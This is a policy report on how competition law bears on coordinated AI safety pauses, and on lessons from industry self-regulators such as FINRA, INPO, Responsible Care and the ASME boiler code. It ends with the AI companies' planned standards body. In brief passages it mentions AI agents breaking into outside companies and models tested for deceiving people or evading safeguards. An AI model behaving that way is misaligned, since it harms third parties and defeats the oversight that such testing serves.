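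The features that make a pause effective also help a plaintiff prove that there was an agreement. A written commitment shows what each company promised. When a company notifies its rivals of a failed test and they stop work, the plaintiff has a record of them acting together. Penalties show that the companies had given up their freedom to change their minds. In the stag hunt described earlier, a developer pauses because it is confident that its rival will too, and any document that gives it this confidence could be evidence for the plaintiff.

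Some ways of dealing with reluctant companies would increase the risk under competition law. A promise that takes effect only when every listed competitor has signed makes it obvious that the companies are relying on one another. If they also refused to sell computing power to a company that wouldn't join, that company could accuse them of a group boycott.

Companies can break competition law through what they tell each other, even if they never agree to pause. Felstead warns that exchanging release dates or pricing plans could help them coordinate without a formal deal. A company that warns others about a dangerous capability should therefore say nothing about when it hopes to sell the model.

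### Legal routes to a pause

Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution, though he sees no sign that Congress will pass one soon. A company that stops work because a statute requires it to is not conspiring with anyone. Encouragement from officials would not protect companies in the same way. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court said that oil companies would have had no immunity even if government employees had tacitly approved their scheme to raise prices.

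The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures, and ventures that notify the Justice Department and the FTC can limit any damages to actual losses. In the example above, the companies would then owe $300 million instead of $900 million. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover developers who jointly designed safety tests or shared technical benchmarks. But it excludes agreements that restrict how participants market or provide their products, so it may not cover a pause. He suggests amending it to allow pauses that have specific safety triggers, a time limit and a transparent process that others can review.

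Since 2004 the same act has also protected standards bodies while they develop standards. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. The protection covers the body but not the companies taking part, so a developer that manipulated a vote could still owe triple damages. It also covers only voluntary standards, which is a problem for anyone who wants to make a pause compulsory.

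Another possible model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption, which Felstead supports, for AI developers who share information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. The exemption would clearly help a developer that wanted to warn its rivals about a dangerous capability, but the draft wording doesn't obviously cover a promise to stop training.

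Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may already give the president some power to help. It allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between companies to help provide for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. For an urgent pause, this could work better than waiting for Congress to act, but it would need the White House's support.

### Agency guidance and review letters

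The Justice Department and the FTC can clarify their own position without a new law. Their 2000 guidelines, which they withdrew in December 2024 without replacing, described "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would not normally challenge. One zone required the companies to have a combined market share of no more than 20%, and another required at least three independent research efforts that could compete with theirs. A pause by most of the leading AI developers would probably have failed both tests.

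In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into what new guidelines should contain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked in its submission for guidance on AI safety and security. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the agencies were still revising the guidelines on 1 July. In mid-November, most of the antitrust experts on a panel run by the same organisation still wanted guidance on AI safety agreements, so developers apparently have neither the old guidelines nor new ones to rely on. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official has said enforcers need to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem.

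Developers can, without waiting for general guidelines, describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may answer that it has no present intention to sue, answer that it will sue, or decline to state its intentions. One panel member in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought such a letter would suit AI safety agreements well, and another said that prompt replies might help. Felstead suspects that developers haven't asked for one because an inconclusive answer could leave them worse off. Even a favourable letter describes only the department's current intentions. States and private plaintiffs can still sue, so a letter would not have prevented *Buist*.

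### The European rule on standards

An agreement among the leading developers would also have to comply with EU law. Article 101 of the EU's main competition treaty specifically mentions agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The case is an uncomfortable precedent for developers who agree to stop improving their products, because it did not involve price fixing. However, AI developers would be pausing to make their products safer, whereas the carmakers agreed to make their cars less clean than they could have been.

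The EU is more welcoming to common standards. According to the Commission's 2023 guidelines, an agreement on a standard normally raises no problem if it meets four conditions:

- Any competitor can take part in writing it.
- The procedure is transparent.
- Nobody has to comply with the standard.
- Everyone can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

A binding safety standard would fail the third condition. That wouldn't automatically make it illegal, but the Commission would have to examine its effects. The companies could also defend it by showing that it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market.

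### Redrafting a pausing agreement

Suppose developers A, B and C have drafted a pausing agreement similar to the one Alaga and Schuett describe. To lower its legal risk, their lawyers might make these changes.

| Clause | First draft | Lower-risk draft | What the developers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | A, B and C sign one contract | Each signs separately with an independent auditor, which accepts any developer | Assurance that all three are bound by the same terms |
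| Tests | The developers agree the tests and thresholds | A standards body with balanced membership writes and publishes them | Speed, and some control over the details |
| Notice | A developer that fails a test tells the others | It tells the auditor, which publishes the type of danger but no product plans | Details that would help the others find the same fault |
| Pause | If one model fails, all three stop work on similar models | The auditor retests similar models, and only developers whose own models fail must stop | Time for everyone to investigate an unfamiliar danger |
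| Scope | Training, deployment and related research all stop | The developer withholds the failed model from use until it has fixed the danger | Any brake on research and new training runs |
| Penalty | A developer that breaks the contract pays a fine | The auditor withdraws its certificate and publishes the reason | Much of the deterrent, unless customers insist on certificates |
| Restart | The three developers decide together | Each resumes when its own model passes | Protection against one developer resuming early |

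Suppose A's model fails a test for attacking computer networks. Under the first draft, B and C would stop work too. Under the lower-risk draft, the auditor would retest their similar models. If B's passed and C's failed, B could carry on and might take customers from the other two. A court would probably see this as developers competing on safety. But if the test had missed the same fault in B's model, B could still make that model more powerful.

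Another serious drawback is that withdrawing a certificate is a weaker penalty than a fine. In the earlier example, a fine had to exceed about $630 million to deter a breach, even with a 90% chance of detection. Withdrawing a certificate would deter a breach as well only if the developer lost at least that much business. Governments and large companies could increase that loss by refusing to buy uncertified models, as long as each decided independently.

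A plaintiff could still claim that the separate contracts formed one agreement, especially if A had signed only after hearing that B and C would. The developers should therefore send the text to the Justice Department for review before any of them signs. The revised contracts would be much closer to a common safety standard than to a coordinated pause. To restore the first draft's simultaneous pause, the developers would need a government order or permission from Congress.

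### The case against a broad exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most members of a U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel opposed an exemption. One panelist said industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another feared that Congress would write rules that new technology would soon make obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily.

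Some critics doubt the companies' motives. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned their sincerity in seeking safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". But a company might consistently want both a binding law and permission to cooperate until it arrives. The critics' case doesn't depend on bad motives. Under a broad exemption, even sincere executives would decide which dangers justified a pause and how long their customers should wait, and nobody outside the industry could easily overrule them.

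It is also unclear how much cooperation the law prevents. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start. The International Center for Law & Economics, however, suggests that legal uncertainty discourages deeper work. It cites a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only publicly released models. The companies may have withheld unreleased models for other reasons, such as protecting trade secrets.

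The evidence better supports a narrow exemption for sharing warnings about dangerous capabilities than a broad one for stopping work. Warnings are urgent and would be of little use to a cartel if they left out prices and product plans. A joint halt harms customers more and is easier to abuse, so a government should order or approve it, set an end date and publish the reasons. Felstead, who wants competition law to allow more safety cooperation, also opposes a general exemption for AI companies. Any exemption could include a safeguard from the Law Reform Institute's draft that would let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct even if the exemption covered it.

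## How self-regulation has worked in other industries

Competition law is more lenient towards a common safety standard than towards a joint pause, but an organisation has to write and enforce the standard. In several risky industries, companies or engineers have set up their own. Governments rely heavily on some of these organisations, but one may have improved its members' reputations more than it reduced air pollution from their plants.

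| Organisation or scheme | What prompted it | Who takes part | Who checks | What a violator can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | A 1938 law on trading outside the stock exchanges | Nearly all US firms that trade securities for the public, by law | FINRA's staff, supervised by a government agency | Money, or the right to work in the industry |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | The Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | Every US nuclear utility, in theory by choice | Teams drawn partly from other companies' plants | Standing among peers, cheaper insurance, sometimes the top managers' jobs |
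| Responsible Care | The Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | Members of the main US chemical trade association | The companies themselves until 2005, then outside certifiers | Membership, in theory |
| Boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) | Boiler explosions | Companies that make boilers for most of North America | Inspectors who usually work for insurers or governments | The right to sell the boiler |

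### FINRA and the market its predecessor failed to police

FINRA is a private non-profit body that regulates US broker-dealers, the firms that trade shares and bonds for customers or on their own account. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken it as a model for the body they are planning. The Maloney Act of 1938 let dealers who traded outside the stock exchanges regulate themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a year later they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). NASD merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 and became FINRA.

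Since 1983, US law has required nearly every securities firm that deals with the public to join an industry self-regulator, now the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes its own rules, but most need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and firms can appeal FINRA's penalties to the SEC. FINRA sends examiners to firms and uses computers to screen trading data.

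Between 2020 and 2024 FINRA expelled 19 firms and barred 1,102 people, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*. In 2024 it brought 730 disciplinary actions and ordered $75.6 million in fines and disgorgement (the surrender of improper profits), plus $24 million in restitution. FINRA has a little over 3,000 member firms, so it expels only about one in a thousand each year. But expulsions and bars are serious threats, because a firm generally can't deal with the public unless it is a member, and a barred person can't work for any member firm.

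Fines on FINRA's scale would hardly deter an AI company. The $630 million needed to deter a single developer in the earlier example is about eight times what FINRA ordered its whole industry to pay in 2024. A similar body for AI would have to rely much more on its power to exclude developers.

The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently from FINRA, found that FINRA's disciplinary actions fell 22% in 2025, to 431, while fines rose from $59 million to $75 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* reported that restitution fell 35%, to about $15 million. The fall in cases could mean better conduct or weaker enforcement. We cannot tell from these figures whether brokers behave better than they would under direct government regulation, because there is no comparable group of US brokers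 outside the system.

There is much better evidence of how the system can fail. The NASD both owned and regulated the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers on Nasdaq, known as market makers, offered to buy a share at one price and sell it at a higher one, and earned money from the difference, called the spread. Prices could move in eighths of a dollar, but the SEC found in a 1996 report that market makers widely quoted many shares only in quarters.

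If dealers would otherwise have bought a share at $20 and sold it at $20⅛, the convention widened the spread from 12.5 cents to at least 25. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would then lose at least $250 instead of $125. Dealers who narrowed the spread sometimes got complaints by phone, or found that other dealers wouldn't trade with them. The Justice Department found no sign that all the dealers had ever met and agreed to the convention.

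The NASD had known about the convention for years. At a meeting of its trading committee in June 1990, one member called it an "ethic", and the committee decided to leave the matter to a traders' association. In 1992 a senior executive described the convention, and the pressure on dealers who broke it, in a memo to top management. When *Forbes* reported the telephone calls the next year, the same executive told colleagues, "I believe this to be true", but the NASD still didn't investigate.

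In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published evidence that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding price quotes in odd eighths of a dollar and might be tacitly colluding. The NASD responded with public denials and research meant to discredit them. It also had a contract with an outside economist that let it block publication by paying $1,000.

The SEC put much of the blame on the dealers' influence over the NASD. Dealers dominated the committees that oversaw Nasdaq, and local committees of members could veto cases that the NASD's staff wanted to bring. The NASD was lax in enforcing other rules too. Between February and December 1994, dealers reported at least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades late, compared with 0.09% on the New York Stock Exchange.

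The NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings. It gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board, moved regulation into a subsidiary separate from the market, and committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement.

Government supervision eventually worked, but the SEC opened its formal inquiry more than four years after that committee meeting, and only after the academic study, press reports and several class actions. Its staff then subpoenaed recordings of traders' telephone lines, which no outside critic could have done, and reviewed thousands of hours of them.

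### Nuclear utilities as one another's hostages

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and in December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They feared that another accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," one chief executive told his peers. Rees took the title of his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) from that remark and judged INPO a surprising success.

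INPO's directors are mostly chief executives of the utilities it inspects. Taylor and Wolak (2012) report in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that INPO's founders had wanted outsiders on the board but concluded that the industry wouldn't accept their authority. The utilities helped write the performance objectives that INPO judges them by.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. When it reported in 2011, INPO was inspecting each of 66 sites every two years. According to the commission, an inspection team has about 20 people. A third work for INPO permanently, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks at the site and another week or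 two reviewing their findings. The inspectors avoid checklists, which they think encourage managers to tick boxes, and look at how people run the plant.

Each site gets a grade from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives and shows them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, 40–50% a 2, and 10–15% a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose site gets a 4 has to explain it at the meeting. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but INPO hadn't given a 5 since the late 1980s. One executive told Rees that seeing the rankings "kind of hits you right between the eyeballs", and called the method management by embarrassment.

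These meetings seem to have changed what executives pay attention to. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear units but knew less about two of its coal units (*Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010).

Embarrassment didn't work on Philadelphia Electric, the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO repeatedly found serious problems at the plant, where managers tolerated poor standards, but the company resisted change. INPO's president wrote a stern letter and met the company's executives. An industry panel then criticised senior management so harshly that the board pushed the top managers into early retirement, and their successors carried out INPO's reforms. Taylor and Wolak treat this as a demonstration of INPO's power, but the company was also under pressure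 from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which could keep the plant closed. The NRC had ordered it shut in March 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty.

The NRC is also involved in less visible ways. INPO meets it four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. The two are still close. The NRC's chair, David Wright, appeared at INPO's conference of chief executives in November 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

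Insurance adds a financial penalty. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the ways it holds utilities to account. After a serious accident at one US reactor, federal law can make the owners of all the others contribute to the damages, so they have an interest in one another's safety. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If he is right, plants effectively have to join.

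The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its plant evaluations confidential so that they can be candid. At first it sent them to the whole industry, and Rees noticed how tactful they were. Chief executives worried about the risks of putting blunt criticism in writing, so the inspectors softened it. INPO later gave each report only to the plant's owner, and Ellis says discussions became more open. The public can't see the grades and has to trust that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would hear about a dangerous plant.

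US nuclear plants have improved a great deal since 1979. Taylor and Wolak measure this by capacity factor, a plant's output as a share of what it could produce running at full power all year. The US average rose from under 50% in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010. INPO's own index of safety and performance nearly doubled between 1995 and 2004.

It is harder to say how much of this INPO caused, because every utility joined, leaving none to compare them with. Over the same period, the NRC changed its oversight, the number of plant operators fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by about 2012, and regulators and electricity markets began to reward companies that kept their plants running. The best evidence that the response to Three Mile Island mattered comes from David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), cited by Taylor and Wolak. Their study found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell faster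 after the accident than before it, and fell most at the plants where it had been highest. Peer pressure should affect those plants most, but the NRC was pressing them too.

INPO can also miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in years of inspections.

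Taylor and Wolak worry that competition could weaken the system. A utility with regulated prices gained little by running a plant that should have been shut down. In a wholesale market, the price can jump from around $50 per megawatt-hour to $3,000, while a nuclear plant's running costs are about $15. At the higher price, a 1,000-megawatt plant would earn nearly $3 million an hour above those costs, so its owner would have a strong reason to postpone a repair.

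### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

In December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas that killed thousands of people. The public blamed chemical companies in general, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry launched Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme, in Canada in 1985. The main US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership, but companies could leave the association and continue making chemicals.

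The association's six codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency plans. They required companies to have certain procedures but not to achieve particular results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without setting an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the end of the 1990s the association hadn't expelled anyone for falling short.

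*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced pollution without penalties for firms that broke its rules. It used the toxic emissions that US factories have had to report since 1987 to follow 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, until 1996. The number of participating firms grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the facilities.

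A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They divided the pounds of each chemical a plant emitted by its reportable quantity, the size of accidental spill at which US law requires emergency action, and added up the results:

weighted emissions = Σ (pounds emitted ÷ reportable quantity)

The reportable quantity is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that emitted 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol would score 10 + 1 = 11. King and Lenox then estimated the expected score for a plant of that size in that branch of the industry. The gap between the actual and expected scores measured how clean the plant was for its type.

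Members polluted more than expected when the programme began. Over the whole period, the industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, but members improved no faster than non-members. In the main statistical model, they improved significantly more slowly.

When King and Lenox used a second model that allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak because it relies only on firms that joined or left during the period. They are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme slowed its members down, but more confident that it didn't speed them up. They also concede that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier.

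After 1990, non-members sped up while members kept their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards companies outside it. Membership could also shield bad members, because outsiders found it harder to tell them from good ones. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. The body apparently protected the members' shared reputation, as they had intended.

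The programme looks better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Because firms with worse records may be more likely to join, they used differences in regulatory pressure over pollution to estimate the effect of membership. This pressure affected whether a firm joined, and they assumed it did not affect how many accidents its plants had. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 per 100 plants. The first figure depends heavily on the assumption about regulatory pressure, so the smaller one seems safer to rely on. Even that implies worthwhile savings, perhaps because accidents destroy a company's own equipment, while much of the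 harm from routine pollution falls on its neighbours.

Responding to critics, an industry spokesman told Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. According to Quality Digest, the association required outside certification from 2005, both at headquarters and at individual plants, and it published members' performance data. King and Lenox had recommended similar measures.

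Third-party certification doesn't seem to have helped much. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after its introduction and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 plants. A likely reason is that the certifiers checked whether a company's management system met a specification, so they could correctly certify a company that had a procedure for reducing pollution even if its pollution was rising.

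The association, now the American Chemistry Council, says that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported a 2% rise in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017, while the 2025 edition reported a 6% fall since 2017. Without figures for comparable non-members, neither change is much evidence of the programme's effect.

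### The boiler code

Steam boilers powered nineteenth-century factories and often exploded. In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Two years later the state passed a boiler law, and a board representing boiler makers, users, insurers and operating engineers wrote detailed rules under it. Ohio followed in 1911. Manufacturers might now have to build a different boiler for each state, and that year ASME, a professional society of engineers, appointed a committee to write a single code. It published the first edition in 1915.

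The engineers could calculate what they were regulating. The pressure that a cylindrical boiler can withstand depends on the strength of its steel (S), the thickness of its wall (t), its inside radius (R) and how strong its seams are compared with solid plate (E). The early code set the maximum working pressure at

P = (S × t × E) ÷ (R × F)

where F is a safety factor of 5. Take a boiler with a radius of 30 inches and half-inch walls, made of steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, with seams 80% as strong as the plate. By this formula it would burst at about 733 pounds per square inch, and the code would allow it to run at 147. An inspector with a ruler and the steel maker's test results could show that an owner was running it too hard. As materials and inspection improved, ASME lowered the factor to 4 and then to 3.5.

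ASME is a private body and can't enforce its code, but nearly every US state and Canadian province has written the code into law. In most states an owner can't legally install a boiler without ASME's mark. ASME reviews a manufacturer's quality controls before allowing it to use the mark. An authorised inspector also checks the boiler during construction and signs the record. These inspectors usually work for a government or an insurer, and an insurer that will have to pay for an explosion has good reason to employ strict ones.

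Explosions became much rarer over the following decades, even though engineers used higher pressures. Nobody can say precisely how much the code contributed, because steel and welding also improved and electric motors replaced many factory boilers. Still, the code has lasted more than a century and governments keep adopting it, which suggests they find it hard to write a better one.

Outsiders' trust in ASME also made its committees worth manipulating. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. One of its executives was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and the chairman helped produce a letter, on ASME's stationery, implying that a rival's device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying the device. The rival sued, and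 in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) the Supreme Court held ASME itself liable, reasoning that a standards body is best placed to stop people from abusing its name. McDonnell & Miller, like the steel companies that packed the vote on plastic conduit, stood to gain a great deal from a small part of a technical standard.

### What separates the stronger bodies from the weaker

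A company that defied Responsible Care could stay in business. Exclusion would ruin a broker or a boiler maker, and probably a nuclear utility. This difference matters more than how often each body excludes anyone. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation needs explicit penalties administered by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge the members and have no stake in sparing them. In a later summary, Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King listed its requirements as pressure from government or campaigners, impartial checks, and a forum for changing the rules.

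The chemical industry's experience after 2005 suggests that impartial checks achieve little unless the rules require a result. Responsible Care's certifiers mostly had management systems to examine, whereas a boiler inspector could measure a boiler's wall. INPO is a partial exception. Its inspectors rely on judgement rather than checklists, but they are experienced operators who spend two weeks watching people do a job the inspectors know well.

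An industry body needs a government regulator to back it up. The Deepwater Horizon commission thought industry policing could supplement government regulation but never replace it, and gave two examples of voluntary schemes that failed. In 2004 the SEC set up a voluntary programme that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The banks misjudged the housing market, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities persuaded the government to accept their voluntary plan for storing coal ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

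The Nasdaq case shows that even a supervisor with ample powers can overlook a problem for years if it waits for the industry body to report it. The NRC, by contrast, inspects plants itself. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

An industry-controlled board can work, despite the Nasdaq scandal. Chief executives run INPO, and it seems to have done its job. Members can police each other well when a violation harms the other members, but they do it poorly when the violation benefits them all. An accident at one nuclear plant would hurt every utility, so utilities wanted to find the careless operator. On Nasdaq, wide spreads made money for dealers in general at their customers' expense, so dealers punished those who broke the convention.

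### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The small number of companies involved makes self-regulation easier. INPO's president could gather the heads of 26 utilities in one room, and only six companies signed the voluntary safety agreement with the White House in September 2026. But each member of such a small group has more power over the body that polices it. If three developers shared the costs of a standards body equally, the body would lose a third of its income by expelling one.

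AI developers also share some of the nuclear utilities' fear that a disaster at one company could bring harsh laws for all of them, but their fear is probably weaker. Governments could close nuclear plants because customers could get electricity from coal or gas. Taylor and Wolak think banks had less reason to police one another because people see finance as essential to the economy. As businesses come to depend on AI models, AI companies may be moving into the same position. Governments did not close the industry after OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies in the summer of 2026.

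Competition is a further obstacle for AI developers. The utilities that founded INPO mostly sold power at regulated prices in separate territories, so they could share techniques and lend one another inspectors with little to lose. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers. OpenAI would be reluctant to let Google's engineers spend two weeks examining an unreleased model, and antitrust lawyers would worry too. The Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* raised the same two objections when the Deepwater Horizon commission presented INPO as a model for oil drilling. A developer close to automating its own research also has the same kind of incentive as the plant owner during a price spike, with much more money at stake.

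Unlike FINRA and the boiler code, an AI standards body has no US licensing law to back it, so a developer can generally train and sell a frontier model without certification. Insurers could partly make up for this by refusing to cover uncertified models. But they would have to estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened, whereas boiler insurers could learn from thousands of explosions.

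The largest gap for AI is in measurement. ASME's committee could require a boiler to withstand five times its working pressure because engineers already knew how to calculate the pressure at which it would burst. Nobody can calculate a comparable margin for an AI model. An AI standard written today would probably contain many procedural requirements, which a developer could meet without becoming much safer, as the chemical companies did.

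An industry-run AI body would probably be better at catching developers who break its rules than at writing strict rules. If one developer skipped a required test to release its model early, its rivals would lose customers and would want the body to act. If the required test were too easy, every developer would save money and time, and none would have a commercial reason to complain. People from outside the industry would therefore be most useful in deciding how demanding the tests should be.

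## The standards body the AI companies plan, and the dispute over it

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body with independent experts on its board and the US government supervising it. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one without government supervision. Some critics fear the companies will write rules too hard for their competitors to meet, while others fear the rules will be too easy on the companies.

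### How the plan formed

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a frontier model even though it had no rules for doing so. It froze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

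A contributor to Lawfare, a law and national security publication, had already suggested in April that AI regulation copy FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokers. In June Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation, and Google's followed the FINRA model. Hassabis published his essay on 14 July, after months of briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other labs. He hoped the new body would be running before the end of the year.

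### What Hassabis proposed

The body would first decide which models it covers. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests setting thresholds on a set of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Any model that met the thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from and whether or not its developer published the weights. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

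At first, developers would voluntarily share each frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get round its safeguards. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

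Hassabis expects the tests to need revising perhaps every three months. The body would at first consult developers about the tests, but would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Industry would probably pay most of the costs, because the body would need a lot of computing power and would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

He would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary". He doesn't say who would make that judgement, which work would slow down or when it could speed up again. The 2023 open letter left the same terms vague, but his plan includes an institution that could settle them.

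The notice period of "up to 30 days" has a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that handed over its model the day before release would comply. The review also protects only against harm after release, so a developer could still spend months using a finished model internally to build the next one. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to address that danger.

It also matters who controls the board, because independent members without a majority could explain why a test was too easy and still be outvoted. In the essay, Hassabis says only that the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, but he told Axios that independent members would hold a majority.

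### How the government dropped out

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy). Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed the plan, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李). The order also lacked enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

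The three companies began talking before Amodei's September essay called for coordination, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they meant to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

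The companies therefore lost the supervisor they originally wanted. They also took on more legal risk, because the White House's encouragement wouldn't protect them under competition law.

### What SAFA would do, and what is undecided

SAFA would have four main functions, according to 李. It would support third-party testing before a developer deploys a model, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn developers' existing promises into specific practices, and decide what qualifications an outside auditor needs.

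These are useful jobs. A rule that names the tests, the pass mark and the deadline is easier to check than a promise to "test for dangerous capabilities", which is so vague that it is hard to break. Shared rules for reporting incidents would let one company learn from another's accident before the press reports it. But several features of Hassabis's proposal are missing or unsettled.

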